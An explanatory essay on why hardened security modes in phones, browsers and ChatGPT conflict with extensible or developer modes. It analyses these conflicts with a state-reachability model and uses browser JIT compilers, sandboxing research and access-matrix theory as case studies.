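# Why safety configurations and power-user configurations end up conflicting

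## Hardened modes, extensible modes and what it means for them to conflict

Phones, web browsers and AI assistants often have an optional hardened mode, which removes or limits features so that fewer attacks can succeed. The guarantee is the vendor's promise that certain things, such as private data reaching an attacker, will not happen while the mode is on. Many of the same products also have an extensible mode, which lets users add code, apps, tools or permissions the vendor has not reviewed. A user might install a phone app from outside the official store (sideloading), load a homemade browser extension, or connect an AI assistant to a company database. Products that offer both modes often make them hard, and sometimes impossible, to use together.

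### Who wants each mode

*Lockdown Mode support* describes Apple's setting for iPhones and Macs as extreme protection for the very few people who might be targeted by mercenary spyware, which private firms build for paying clients. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents OpenAI's setting as intended for executives and security teams at prominent organisations, though OpenAI opened it to personal accounts that June. Google's Advanced Protection for Android is meant for a wider audience, and *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* tells readers that they need no security expertise to benefit from it.

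People who want an extensible mode usually have work that the vendor did not foresee, such as testing their own software or running an in-house app that no store carries. ChatGPT's Developer Mode, for instance, lets the assistant use any tool that connects through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data), including tools that change or delete data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls it "powerful but dangerous" and says it is intended for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely.

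The two groups are often the same people. A developer at a bank may handle confidential customer records, which make the developer worth attacking, and write small tools to process them as part of the job. This overlap is probably not a coincidence, since access to valuable systems attracts attackers and also creates a need for custom software. OpenAI faced this problem with its business customers from the start. Some of their essential work depends on connected apps, so OpenAI let their administrators decide which apps stay available to people in Lockdown Mode.

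### Four degrees of conflict

In the sharpest conflicts, turning one mode on turns the other off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June 2026 that this happens with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode. That may have changed, because according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, users can now add an outside tool server without turning on Developer Mode. Other hardened modes remove many features with a single switch. Android's Advanced Protection, for example, blocks apps from unknown sources along with much else, so a person who wants to keep just one of the blocked features has to give up all the protection. Some hardened modes allow exceptions by site, app or chat, as when Apple lets users exempt a trusted website from Lockdown Mode's browser limits. The two kinds of mode can also work together,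 as when a company's administrator keeps chosen apps running for staff in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

These degrees describe what a user encounters, but they are a poor guide to the cause. A complete exclusion may result only from a product decision, while an exception may hide an unresolved conflict. When a user exempts a website, the guarantee no longer applies to that website, and whether it still holds everywhere else depends on what can pass from the exempt part of the system to the rest.

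### Attack surface, sandboxes and least privilege

Hardened modes rest on some old ideas in computer security. One is the attack surface, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary entry *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Apple's Lockdown Mode shrinks this surface by blocking most types of message attachment, and web fonts may fail to display while it is on. The code that draws fonts is intricate and takes input from strangers, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way in. Almost any feature enlarges the attack surface, whatever its purpose.

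A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits what a program can read, change or contact. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a survey of ten years of research papers, defines it as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software components. According to the survey, sandboxing is useful because vetting a large and complicated program may be hopeless, whereas vetting the relatively simple sandbox around it is feasible. Browsers and Android both rely on sandboxes for this reason, and running strangers' code safely mostly depends on them too.

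The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Accidents then do less damage, and there are fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege. For example, an airline booking agent may need to make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but doesn't need to print the full passenger list.

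The words "the job" create the difficulty for power users. A vendor can work out what privileges a reservation agent needs, but not what somebody needs to run programs that do not exist yet. Choosing an extensible mode in effect means asking the vendor to leave the job undefined. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default and grant it only for a reason. If a designer then makes a mistake, the system usually refuses something it should allow, and a user soon complains. The opposite mistake lets an intruder in and may go unnoticed. This is a respectable argument for blocking features that nobody has shown to be dangerous. However, Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and one of the principles was that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

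### A guarantee as a set of forbidden states

We can define conflict more exactly by modeling a product as a collection of states. A state fully describes the situation at one moment: which programs are running, what each has read, and what has left the device. A step takes the system from one state to another. A guarantee is a list of states that the system must never reach. In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019) calls such requirements safety properties and notes that if a system violates one, it is possible to point to where the violation happened.

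Let T be the set of steps available to the system, F the set of forbidden states, and R(T) the set of all states that some chain of steps in T can reach from the starting state. The guarantee holds when R(T) and F have no state in common. A feature adds a set of new steps, N. The feature conflicts with the guarantee when

R(T) ∩ F = ∅, but R(T ∪ N) ∩ F ≠ ∅.

A new step can make a forbidden state reachable without ending in one itself, if it leads to a state from which an existing step does. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point by asking whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, one must check not just whether O'Hara has access now, but whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on up the chain.

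An example with four states shows how this works. Suppose a developer keeps a confidential customer list on a laptop and wants to use a plug-in that a stranger wrote. In the state Clean, no plug-in is running. In Installed, the plug-in is running but has not read the list. In Copied, the plug-in has a copy of the list in memory. In Leaked, the only forbidden state, the stranger has the list. The step "install" leads from Clean to Installed, "read" from Installed to Copied, and "send" from Copied to Leaked.

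| Steps available | States the laptop can reach | Guarantee holds? | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | Yes | No plug-in |
| Install, send | Clean, Installed | Yes | A plug-in that can go online but cannot open the list |
| Install, read | Clean, Installed, Copied | Yes | A plug-in that can work on the list but cannot go online |
| Install, read, send | All four | No | A plug-in that can do both |

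A blunt hardened mode stops at the top row. In the two middle rows, the user keeps the plug-in and the list is still protected, because the plug-in either has no access to the file or runs in a sandbox with no network connection. Saltzer and Schroeder call the sandboxed arrangement confinement, meaning that a borrowed program may use the data but the system ensures that the program cannot release them.

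Whether the developer has lost anything depends on what the plug-in is for. If it only sorts the list, it doesn't need the network, and the developer loses nothing. If it checks the addresses against an online map, the developer needs some version of the "send" step. A designer could restrict that step to sending data only to the map company. That might be good enough, depending on who runs the map service and who can read the data sent there.

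In this model, removing steps can never make a new state reachable, so any subset of a safe set of features is also safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this for AI systems built from separate capabilities. A vendor can therefore always defend a guarantee by removing more features. Taken to the extreme, this is absurd, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as a writer observed in the software newsletter Computer Things. So a guarantee is useful only alongside an account of what people can still do.

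Features that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so reviewing plug-ins one at a time can miss the danger. In the table, "install" is safe with either "read" or "send", but all three together leak the list. Spera's smallest example has two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one that appears only when both are present. Security researchers have known of such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded task runs from two public collections contained a capability that needed several others at once. Those were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check to book a trip, so the figure is evidence that combinations matter in real tool use but gives little indication of how often they cause harm.

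One gap in the model is that it treats every feature as adding steps, when some features take steps away from an attacker. Removing an ad blocker or a security update can make a system less safe, and the rule about selections from a safe set then fails. A more serious gap is that designers can draw only the steps they know about. A flaw in the plug-in's sandbox would restore the "send" step without anyone having put it there, and much of what a hardened mode does is remove features suspected of containing unknown steps like that one. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, and thought it hard to prove because the proof would have to cover every possible threat.

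OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that the setting does not guarantee protection against exfiltration (getting private data out to someone who should not have it), and lists unforeseen combinations of capabilities among the reasons. So in practice, a vendor's guarantee is often a promise that certain known paths are closed, with a reasonable hope that fewer unknown ones remain.

### Necessary, costly or chosen

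Once the feature and the guarantee are both specified, we can classify the conflict between them. In a necessary conflict, no design can offer the feature and keep the guarantee. In a trade-off conflict, a design can keep both, but it is slower, takes more engineering work or is less convenient. In a chosen conflict, a workable way to keep both is available, but the vendor withholds it from some or all users.

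The clearest evidence that a conflict is necessary is that the feature, as the user wants it, includes a step the hardened mode forbids. If the developer insists on a plug-in that may read the list and send anything anywhere, no engineering will remove the conflict. An engineer's failure to find a design that satisfies both modes is much weaker evidence, because somebody else may find one later.

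Occasionally there is a mathematical proof, as for AI agents that can run any program on a general-purpose computer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can correctly classify all such agents as safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes, so a checker that could classify all such agents could also tell whether any given program will finish. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. With limits on memory and running time, the question is computable, but the paper shows that answering it is still intractable in general.

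This result rules out only a checker that correctly predicts, for every possible agent, whether the agent will run something dangerous. A sandbox with no network connection doesn't need that prediction, because it removes the "send" step whatever the program computes, although some harmless programs will stop working. Running arbitrary programs necessarily conflicts with knowing in advance which of them are dangerous, but the result does not settle whether it also conflicts with keeping one customer list from leaving one laptop.

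To show that resolving a conflict has serious drawbacks, somebody has to build a design that keeps both the protection and the conflicting feature, then measure those drawbacks. The measurement might be a benchmark run with and without the protection, a count of tasks that no longer work, or an estimate of engineering time. Google warns, for example, that a memory check in Advanced Protection, which helps stop apps from corrupting memory, may slow a phone down, but it doesn't say by how much. A research prototype also provides some evidence, though it tends to leave out the years of maintenance that a shipped product needs.

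The best evidence that a vendor chose a conflict is that it already ships the combination elsewhere, perhaps to business customers or on another platform. A competitor's product that offers the combination can also be evidence. In either case, one has to check that the guarantee still holds. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode places fixed limits on apps in personal accounts, while administrators of managed workspaces can choose which apps to keep. This difference alone doesn't show whether the combination works and could be offered to personal users too, or whether administrators are accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for their apps. OpenAI does warn that enabled apps may leave some risk.

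A vendor may have sound reasons for a chosen conflict, in which it withholds something that works. The line between costly and chosen conflicts is blurred, because a vendor that declines to pay for a known design has also made a choice. It is more useful to call a conflict costly if the work remains to be done, and chosen if a working version already exists but some users cannot have it. A bundle can contain all three sorts of conflict, so each feature has to be tested separately.

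## Fast script compilers in browsers: a feature that keeps protections switched off

Edge, Safari and Chrome on Android all restrict the just-in-time (JIT) compiler in their hardened modes. This compiler speeds up a web page's scripts by turning them into machine code as they run. Browsers are extensible because every page can bring its own programs, and fast compilation is a large part of why those programs now include games and code editors. But the JIT compiler has a long record of security flaws, and while it is on, the browser has to keep at least one protection switched off that would make other flaws harder to exploit.

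### How a JIT compiler works

Most web scripts are written in JavaScript, a language in which programmers don't have to declare whether a value is a number or text. The simplest way to run such a script is with an interpreter, a program that goes through the instructions one at a time and works out what each requires. To run a function add(a, b) that returns a + b, the interpreter has to check whether a and b are numbers, which it should add, or text, which it should join. It repeats this check on every call, even if a page calls the function a million times.

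SpiderMonkey, the script engine in Firefox, avoids most of the repetition, as *CacheIR* (de Mooij, Gaudet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with this same function. While the function runs in slower code, the engine records the kinds of value it receives. If they have all been whole numbers after many calls, the engine writes machine code for that case alone, which checks that a and b are both whole numbers, adds them and returns the result. The two checks are called guards. When a script later passes in text, a guard fails and the engine performs what Mozilla's *How SpiderMonkey Optimizes* calls a bailout. It rewrites the stack, the region of memory that records which function called which, to look as though the slower code had been running all along.

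Much of the speed and many of the flaws come from dropping checks that seem unnecessary. JavaScript requires a check that every access to a list falls inside the list. If the compiler can prove that a loop touches only the first ten items of a ten-item list, it leaves the check out. A bug in that reasoning produces machine code that reads or writes memory beyond the list. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mohabi* that writing the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not help, because the faulty access is in the code the compiler generates.

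Attackers routinely exploit such bugs. Microsoft's Edge browser uses the same script engine as Chrome, V8. Johnathan Norman (2021) wrote in *Super Duper Secure Mode* that Edge's vulnerability research team could more or less paste a new V8 bug into an existing template and have a working attack fairly quickly.

### Memory that a program writes and then runs

Ordinary programs keep their machine code in memory they can't modify and their data in writable memory that can't be executed. An attacker who can write to such a program's memory still can't simply add new instructions and run them. A JIT compiler, however, has to write new instructions and run them to do its job. V8 used memory that was readable, writable and executable at once, which gave attackers a convenient place to put their own code.

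Windows has a protection called Arbitrary Code Guard (ACG), which stops a process from generating machine code while it runs. ACG can't distinguish a compiler generating code for add(a, b) from an attacker generating code to steal passwords, so it would have blocked both. Microsoft therefore left ACG off in the renderer, the process that handles web pages and so receives the most untrusted input. In the model of states and steps, running a page's scripts fast and carrying out the attack both require the same step, "write new code and run it".

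V8's JIT also kept Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) switched off in Edge's renderer. One part of CET is a shadow stack, a second copy of the addresses to which functions return when they finish. Attackers often overwrite those addresses to take control of a program, and the processor can detect the change by comparing the two copies. Norman attributed the conflict to how V8's JIT worked but gave no details. A likely reason is that the engine rewrites the stack for its own purposes, so the copies no longer match. This conflict has been easier to resolve than the one with ACG. Sharma and colleagues list shadow stacks among the hardware features that V8's newer defences use with the JIT running, so engineers have found ways around the problem.

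### Microsoft's experiment in 2021

In August 2021 Microsoft offered testers of Edge an experimental setting called Super Duper Secure Mode, which turned off the JIT and turned on CET, with ACG to follow. Norman reported that roughly 45% of the catalogued V8 vulnerabilities "after 2019" concerned the JIT, but *Microsoft announces new 'Super Duper Secure Mode' for Edge* (Cimpanu, 2021) gives that figure for 2019 alone. A Mozilla analysis had found that more than half of the Chrome exploits caught in real attacks abused a JIT bug. Norman expected that turning off the JIT would remove about half the bugs, and that the protections this made possible would make the remaining half harder to exploit.

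Disabling the compiler affected performance very differently depending on what the team measured. JavaScript benchmark scores fell by as much as 58%, but most results did not change in hundreds of lab tests that imitated real sites. Where pages did load more slowly, the slowdown averaged about 17%. Power use fell by 15% on average in some tests and rose by 11% in others, and the only changes in start-up time were improvements.

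Ordinary pages spend much of their time on things other than heavy calculation, which probably explains most of the gap. De Mooij and colleagues found something similar in Firefox. Its most aggressive compiler doubled the score on JetStream, a benchmark with many intensive calculations, but added only about 13% on Speedometer, which simulates someone using to-do-list apps.

Microsoft also tested whether people notice when the JIT is off. *Introducing Enhanced Security for Microsoft Edge* (Norman, 2022) reports that the team turned it off for some colleagues without telling them what had changed. When asked weeks later whether they had noticed anything, they always said no. Norman also wrote that 84% of the users who opted in were satisfied with the trade-offs. PortSwigger's *Microsoft enhances Edge browser security with new features* quotes a more exact statement by Norman, that 84% of those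 who enabled the mode never disabled it. Leaving the mode on is weaker evidence of satisfaction, since some users may have forgotten about it and all of them had volunteered for a security experiment.

Users who turned the mode off complained more often about features and sites that didn't work than about speed. Of these users, 42% described problems with WebAssembly, 29% named website compatibility, and 15% chose slow page loads. WebAssembly is a low-level format that lets web pages run programs written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust. V8 compiled it with the same kind of machinery as JavaScript, so it stopped working when the JIT was turned off.

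### What Edge, Apple and Android turn off

Microsoft released the mode to ordinary Edge users in November 2021. The Record's *Microsoft silently enables Super Duper Secure Mode for Edge* reported that Norman was excited but said the mode would have to be on by default to really matter. Microsoft still lists "off" as the default in its documentation, though it adds that some users may find the mode on because of testing. The mode, now called enhanced security mode, disables the JIT and enables ACG and the shadow stack. Users can choose Balanced, which exempts the sites they visit often, or Strict, which covers every site.

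Apple's Lockdown Mode turns off the JIT in Safari, along with many other features. Alexis Lours tested an early version and found that WebAssembly and MP3 playback were also unavailable (*The impact of iOS 16 Lockdown mode in Safari*, 2022). Daring Fireball's *Apple Disables WebKit's JIT in Lockdown Mode* reports that Lours's Speedometer results were about two-thirds lower. In March 2026, the WebKit developer Chris Dumez removed the operating system's permission to run a JIT from Lockdown Mode's web process on Macs (*Do not give JIT-related entitlement to com.apple.WebKit.WebContent.CaptivePortal*). The process no longer used a JIT, but an attacker who took it over might have used the permission.

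Android's Advanced Protection is milder and turns off only V8's higher-level optimising compilers, according to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android*, which estimates that this would have mitigated about half of the patched V8 flaws known to have been exploited. Chrome's developers kept a simpler "baseline" compiler on to avoid breaking WebAssembly, so Chrome still generates machine code as it runs, according to final (2024), who posts for the hardened Android system GrapheneOS. Chrome's setting therefore brings most of the first benefit Norman described, fewer exploitable bugs, but a ban on new machine code would still break the browser.

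### Exceptions by site

All three vendors let people turn fast compilation back on for particular sites. Edge's Balanced mode does much of this automatically. As Norman described the design, the browser keeps an engagement score from 0 to 100 for each site. The score rises when the user returns to the site, spends time there or plays media, and decays when the user stays away. The browser doesn't apply the extra protection to familiar sites. New users, who have no scores yet, start with a list of popular sites, which is gradually phased out as they browse.

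Norman had a security reason for giving each user a different list. Many sites have flaws that let an attacker insert a script into their pages. If every copy of Edge exempted the same sites, attackers would know where to look for such a flaw. The starter list of popular sites seems to lose this advantage. An attacker who has studied one person may also know which news site that person regularly reads. Strict mode is the better choice for people targeted this way, although Microsoft considers it unsuitable for most users because they may have to configure exceptions by hand to do their normal tasks.

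Chrome can run each site in its own process, called site isolation, to keep an exception for one site from weakening the protection of others. An attacker who takes over one site's process then needs another bug to reach the other sites. Google allows exceptions only on devices that support full site isolation, which are all desktop computers and Android devices with at least 2 GB of memory. Without isolation, a hostile page might share a process with an exempt site and gain access to the compiler that the user had turned on only for the exempt site.

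Isolation should mostly confine the damage from a badly chosen exception to the exempt site. Exceptions are therefore reasonable for someone who needs one demanding web app, such as an employee whose company allows the optimising compilers on its main online services and blocks them everywhere else. They are much less useful to someone whose work is trying out unfamiliar programs on unfamiliar sites.

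### DrumBrake: restoring WebAssembly without a JIT

To address the most common complaint, Microsoft wrote DrumBrake, a WebAssembly interpreter. It runs WebAssembly without first compiling it to machine code, so it can work with ACG on. Norman announced it in February 2022 and expected it to use less memory than the compiler but perform worse on intensive calculations. Microsoft now warns developers that the interpreter may be slower than they expect and recommends adding their site as an exception. Apple later did something similar. The forum thread *Safari now supports JITless Wasm* quotes WebKit's announcement that Safari 18.4 can run WebAssembly with the JIT disabled.

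DrumBrake had serious flaws of its own. In *Enhanced Insecurity Mode*, a 2026 conference talk, security researchers Wang and Chen reported 23 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run arbitrary code through the interpreter. In various cases, the interpreter confused one type of object with another, miscalculated positions in memory, used memory after the browser had freed it, or kept executing when it should have stopped. They concluded that the flaws completely defeated the mode's guarantees. Microsoft has patched all 23.

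Removing features alone cannot make a new forbidden state reachable, but Microsoft also replaced the compiler with DrumBrake, a WebAssembly interpreter that runs only when the JIT is off. This new code gave attackers additional steps to take. People who never needed WebAssembly were arguably safer without it, because a hostile page could now send instructions to the interpreter.

GrapheneOS uses DrumBrake in its own browser, Vanadium. A user on the GrapheneOS forum argued that this added a huge attack surface, and someone replying on the project's behalf called that "completely wrong". They accepted that DrumBrake will have vulnerabilities but argued that the realistic alternative is a JIT, which is more complicated and rules out other hardening. More and more sites need WebAssembly and offer no substitute, so without DrumBrake the project would eventually have had to turn the JIT back on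 by default.

I̶t is a good argument about what a general-purpose browser should ship, but the reply has no count of flaws to support it.

The 23 flaws Wang and Chen found don't settle the comparison either, because two skilled people spent a year looking for them and nobody has reported the result of an equal effort against V8's baseline compiler. The reply also suggests a switch for WebAssembly that is independent of the JIT, which would let people who don't need WebAssembly avoid both risks.

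### Mohabi: keeping the JIT and confining the engine

Even an interpreter with no bugs would leave many attacks possible. Sharma and colleagues note that turning off the JIT would not have prevented 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's script engine in 2025. The sample is small, but it implies that turning off the JIT would prevent a little over half of exploits, which is close to Google's estimate and Microsoft's older one. Their alternative, presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026, keeps the compiler and puts the whole script engine in a sandbox. The prototype is a modified Firefox called Mohabi, short for "Monkey Habitat".

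Mohabi uses software-based fault isolation, which confines the engine's code to one region of memory inside the browser's process. Running the engine in a separate process would be too slow, because it constantly exchanges messages with the rest of the browser. Suppose the region runs from address 5,000 to 5,999. Before every write, extra instructions keep only the last three digits of the target address and add 5,000. A proper write to 5,412 still goes to 5,412. A corrupted write aimed at 73,412, elsewhere in the browser, also goes to 5,412, where it can corrupt the engine's data but nothing outside the region. Mohabi does this in binary, with a region of 256 GiB.

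Similar instructions keep jumps inside the region and stop an attacker from jumping past a check into the middle of an instruction. A small trusted program screens requests to the operating system and allows only safe ones. Mohabi does not restrict reads, on the grounds that site isolation already keeps other sites' secrets out of the process.

The compiler is also inside the sandbox, so an attacker may control it. A separate validator inspects all new machine code and rejects any that lacks the extra instructions. During development it caught mistakes such as the compilers filling unused space with zeros, which the processor would have read as an unprotected write to memory. Mohabi writes code through a second view of the memory that exists only outside the sandbox, so that no other part of the engine can alter the code after inspection. This also lets the validator check only the new code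 rather than the whole page, and it made the overhead of updates negligible, whereas an earlier method had doubled the total overhead.

Separating the engine from Firefox was a big job because the browser calls it through more than 2,250 functions, from roughly ten times as many places, and web pages can trigger up to 15,700 kinds of call in the other direction. The team, which included three Mozilla engineers, did it largely by changing the tools that already generate the connecting code. The safety of the rest of the browser now depends on about 11,000 lines of code being correct, rather than on the engine's roughly 784,000 lines.

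That assumes the browser checks everything the engine returns, and so far it doesn't. A hijacked engine could pass Firefox a false memory address and get Firefox to do the damage. Mohabi checks for this in some important cases, but Sharma and colleagues call full coverage an open challenge. Their security evidence is reasoning about known attack techniques and a few recent Firefox bugs, and they acknowledge that a proper evaluation would take extended real use. The prototype also runs only on x86-64 processors, which excludes most phones.

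The record of V8's own sandbox is a reason for caution. The sandbox reduces speed by only about 1%, but it leaves the compilers outside as trusted code, and people have found more than 150 bugs in it. Sharma and colleagues argue that Mohabi's boundary is easier to secure. This is plausible, but DrumBrake also looked safe before anyone spent a year attacking it.

### The cost for one script

Sharma and colleagues report Mohabi's overhead as a drop in benchmark score of 24.43% on Speedometer (from 6.81 to 5.14) and 24.82% on JetStream. The score is inversely proportional to running time, so a drop of a fraction d increases a running time t to t / (1 − d). With the Speedometer drop, a script that took 100 milliseconds would take 100 / (1 − 0.2443), or about 132 milliseconds. The table converts the other measurements the same way, each relative to the same browser with its JIT on.

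| Option | Measured result | Time for a 100 ms script |
|---|---|---|
| JIT on, no new sandbox | Starting point | 100 ms |
| JIT on, inside Mohabi | Speedometer score down 24.43% | 132 ms |
| JIT off, Firefox | Speedometer score down 53% | 213 ms |
| JIT off, Edge in 2021 | Worst benchmark score down 58% | 238 ms |
| JIT off, Safari in 2022 | Speedometer score down about two-thirds | About 300 ms |
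| JIT off, Firefox, older tests | JITs give a 3.5 to 7 times speed-up | 350 to 700 ms |

The speed-up in the last row comes from de Mooij and colleagues, who used older benchmarks and a different machine, so it need not match the 53% loss that Sharma and colleagues measured. How much users notice the slowdown also depends on what they are doing. Few would notice an extra tenth of a second when opening a menu. But if a web app takes 10 seconds to process a video, it would take about 13 seconds in Mohabi and perhaps 70 seconds without a JIT, at the upper end of the range. This is probably why most of Microsoft's volunteers were content, while people who run demanding programs in a browser have more reason to object.

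An exception for the site brings the time back to 100 milliseconds but removes the protection there. A user who trusts the video app may find that acceptable.

### Which kind of conflict this is

Whether the conflict is necessary depends on the guarantee. ACG guarantees that a process will never generate new machine code, so compiling scripts inside that process necessarily conflicts with it. Mohabi doesn't change this, because it still generates code and only limits what the code can do. A designer could avoid the conflict by moving the compiler into another process, and Sharma and colleagues mention earlier production browsers that did something similar. This has drawbacks, including giving attackers the compiler's process as a new target.

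Most users care less about how code gets into memory than about whether a malicious page can take over their browser. Providing that broader protection while keeping the JIT looks demanding. Mohabi adds about a third to running time on these benchmarks, and someone would still have to complete its boundary checks and maintain the whole system. Until the remaining work is done, vendors who turn off the JIT for people at high risk have no ready alternative to offer. If Mozilla shipped a complete version that withstood attack, removing the JIT without offering the sandbox as another option would be harder to defend.

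The conflict over running WebAssembly without a JIT was also difficult to resolve, and Microsoft's solution had drawbacks, including new vulnerabilities. In Chrome on Android, the conflict is closer to a choice. Its developers kept the baseline compiler to support WebAssembly, but final reported in July 2024 that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had accepted DrumBrake. Vanadium uses DrumBrake to offer WebAssembly with the JIT fully off. Google may have good reasons to hold back, such as the 23 serious flaws.

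Apple's restrictions on JITs in other companies' iPhone apps are more clearly a choice. Apple generally forbids them on security grounds, although Safari uses one outside Lockdown Mode. After EU law required Apple to allow other browser engines, it built a framework that lets them use a JIT, but only if Apple authorises the developer and the developer commits to conditions such as prompt security updates. Daring Fireball defends this as the best available option, since unrestricted access would expose users and a ban would make rival browsers 65 to 90% slower. That defence is reasonable for browsers, which constantly handle hostile pages. But Apple doesn't offer this working mechanism to developers who want a JIT in other kinds of apps.

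## Browser extensions: why code from strangers is hard to fit inside a guarantee

A browser normally keeps a web page's scripts away from other sites' data. But an extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser, often needs access to every page the user opens. An ad blocker has to deal with adverts on any site, and a password manager has to recognise any login form. To guarantee that private data won't reach an attacker, a vendor has to know what an extension could do with its access and whether it could pass that access to another program. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every possible system.

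### When a right can leak

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one program can have rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own".

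Programs change the table through commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right in a cell, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it before. The starting table is safe for a right if no series of commands can leak it. Owners often share their files on purpose, so the test is only useful after removing trusted subjects from the table. It then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right among themselves.

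Suppose the developer with the confidential customer list wants an extension called Formatter to read it, but wants to keep it from another extension called Uploader. The system has three commands:

- **Grant:** if a subject owns a file, enter "read" for any other subject and that file.
- **Pair:** enter "partner" for any two subjects.
- **Share:** if a subject can read a file and has "partner" over another subject, enter "read" for that other subject and the file.

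The developer uses Grant to let Formatter read the list. The table below shows what the two extensions can do next. It leaves out the developer, whom we trust.

| Moment | Formatter's rights | Uploader's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the list | None |
| After Pair | Read the list, partner over Uploader | None |
| After Share | Read the list, partner over Uploader | Read the list |

Uploader can now read the list, although the developer never allowed it. Pair and Share are each harmless alone, like the plug-in's "read" and "send" steps.

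Each of these commands performs a single operation, and Harrison and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide safety for such systems. With g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects, the shortest series of commands that sets up a leak has at most

g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

commands. The example has three kinds of right, two subjects and three objects (the list and the two extensions), so the limit is 3 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 37. In fact one command, Pair, is enough to set up the leak. Trying every series of up to 37 commands would take far too long, but for any given set of commands there is a much quicker method. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original analysis, which treated these systems as though rights could only accumulate. In this example they can only accumulate, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

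Real systems rarely fit the restriction to one operation, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Harrison and colleagues showed that, without the restriction, an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless strip of cells according to fixed rules. Each cell is represented by a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell is represented by a right that the cell's subject has over itself. The subject for the cell being read also has a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Commands check for the current symbol and state and replace them as the machine's rules require. When the machine moves past the last cell represented so far, a command creates a new subject.

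One of these rights stands for the machine's final state and enters the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always determine whether a right will leak could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will finish. No procedure can do that, for the same reason that Franco and Gershenson's perfect checker for AI agents is impossible.

Some restrictions help more than others. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, lists the problem as undecidable even when no command can remove anything. If no command can create subjects or objects, the problem is decidable because the table can take only finitely many forms, but solving it may still take impractically long. However, *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for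 which the problem can be solved in time proportional to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues said explicitly that the theorem leaves room for proofs about particular systems and for algorithms that cover whole classes of them. It doesn't show that Chrome, Firefox or any other product is unsafe, or that nobody could prove it safe. A designer can choose rules simple enough to check. Browsers now do something like this by giving each extension a fixed list of permissions, which it can't formally transfer to another extension.

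The theorem is also about rights rather than information. Formatter could read the customer list and send Uploader a copy without changing the table. Most of the trouble with browser extensions comes from this kind of copying, because many extensions need to read pages and contact a server to do their job.

### Firefox's old add-ons

Firefox's original system gave every add-on the same rights, which Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015) described as complete access to the browser's internal workings. Like Firefox itself, add-ons used XUL, a language for describing menus and windows, and XPCOM, which connects components written in different programming languages. Some add-ons changed Firefox's own functions by finding and replacing text in the functions' code, so even reformatting a function could break them. A malicious add-on could record everything the user typed or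 alter the password manager to send passwords to a stranger.

In a 2010 talk about Jetpack, an earlier attempt to replace the add-on system, Warner said 170 million add-ons were in daily use and called them a big reason to prefer Firefox. Add-ons also gave users a strong reason to avoid upgrades.

Firefox originally ran web pages and its own interface in one process. Mozilla's Electrolysis project moved pages into a separate process so that a sandbox could restrict them. Before the change, an add-on that highlighted phone numbers could read and edit a paragraph directly, because the page was in the same memory. Afterward, the add-on had to send a message asking for the text, wait for a reply and send another message with the edit. Mozilla built wrappers that sent these messages automatically, so that old add-ons could keep using pages as if they were in the same process. But an add-on that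 examined thousands of items on a page might have to wait for thousands of replies, and some kinds of access didn't work at all. Mozilla called the wrappers a huge investment that was still slow and somewhat unreliable.

The sandbox caused more trouble, because it took away abilities that old add-ons relied on, such as opening files. Some of Firefox's newer processes, such as the one for graphics, had no JavaScript engine, so add-ons couldn't run there. Adding an engine would have made those processes more complicated and harder to secure.

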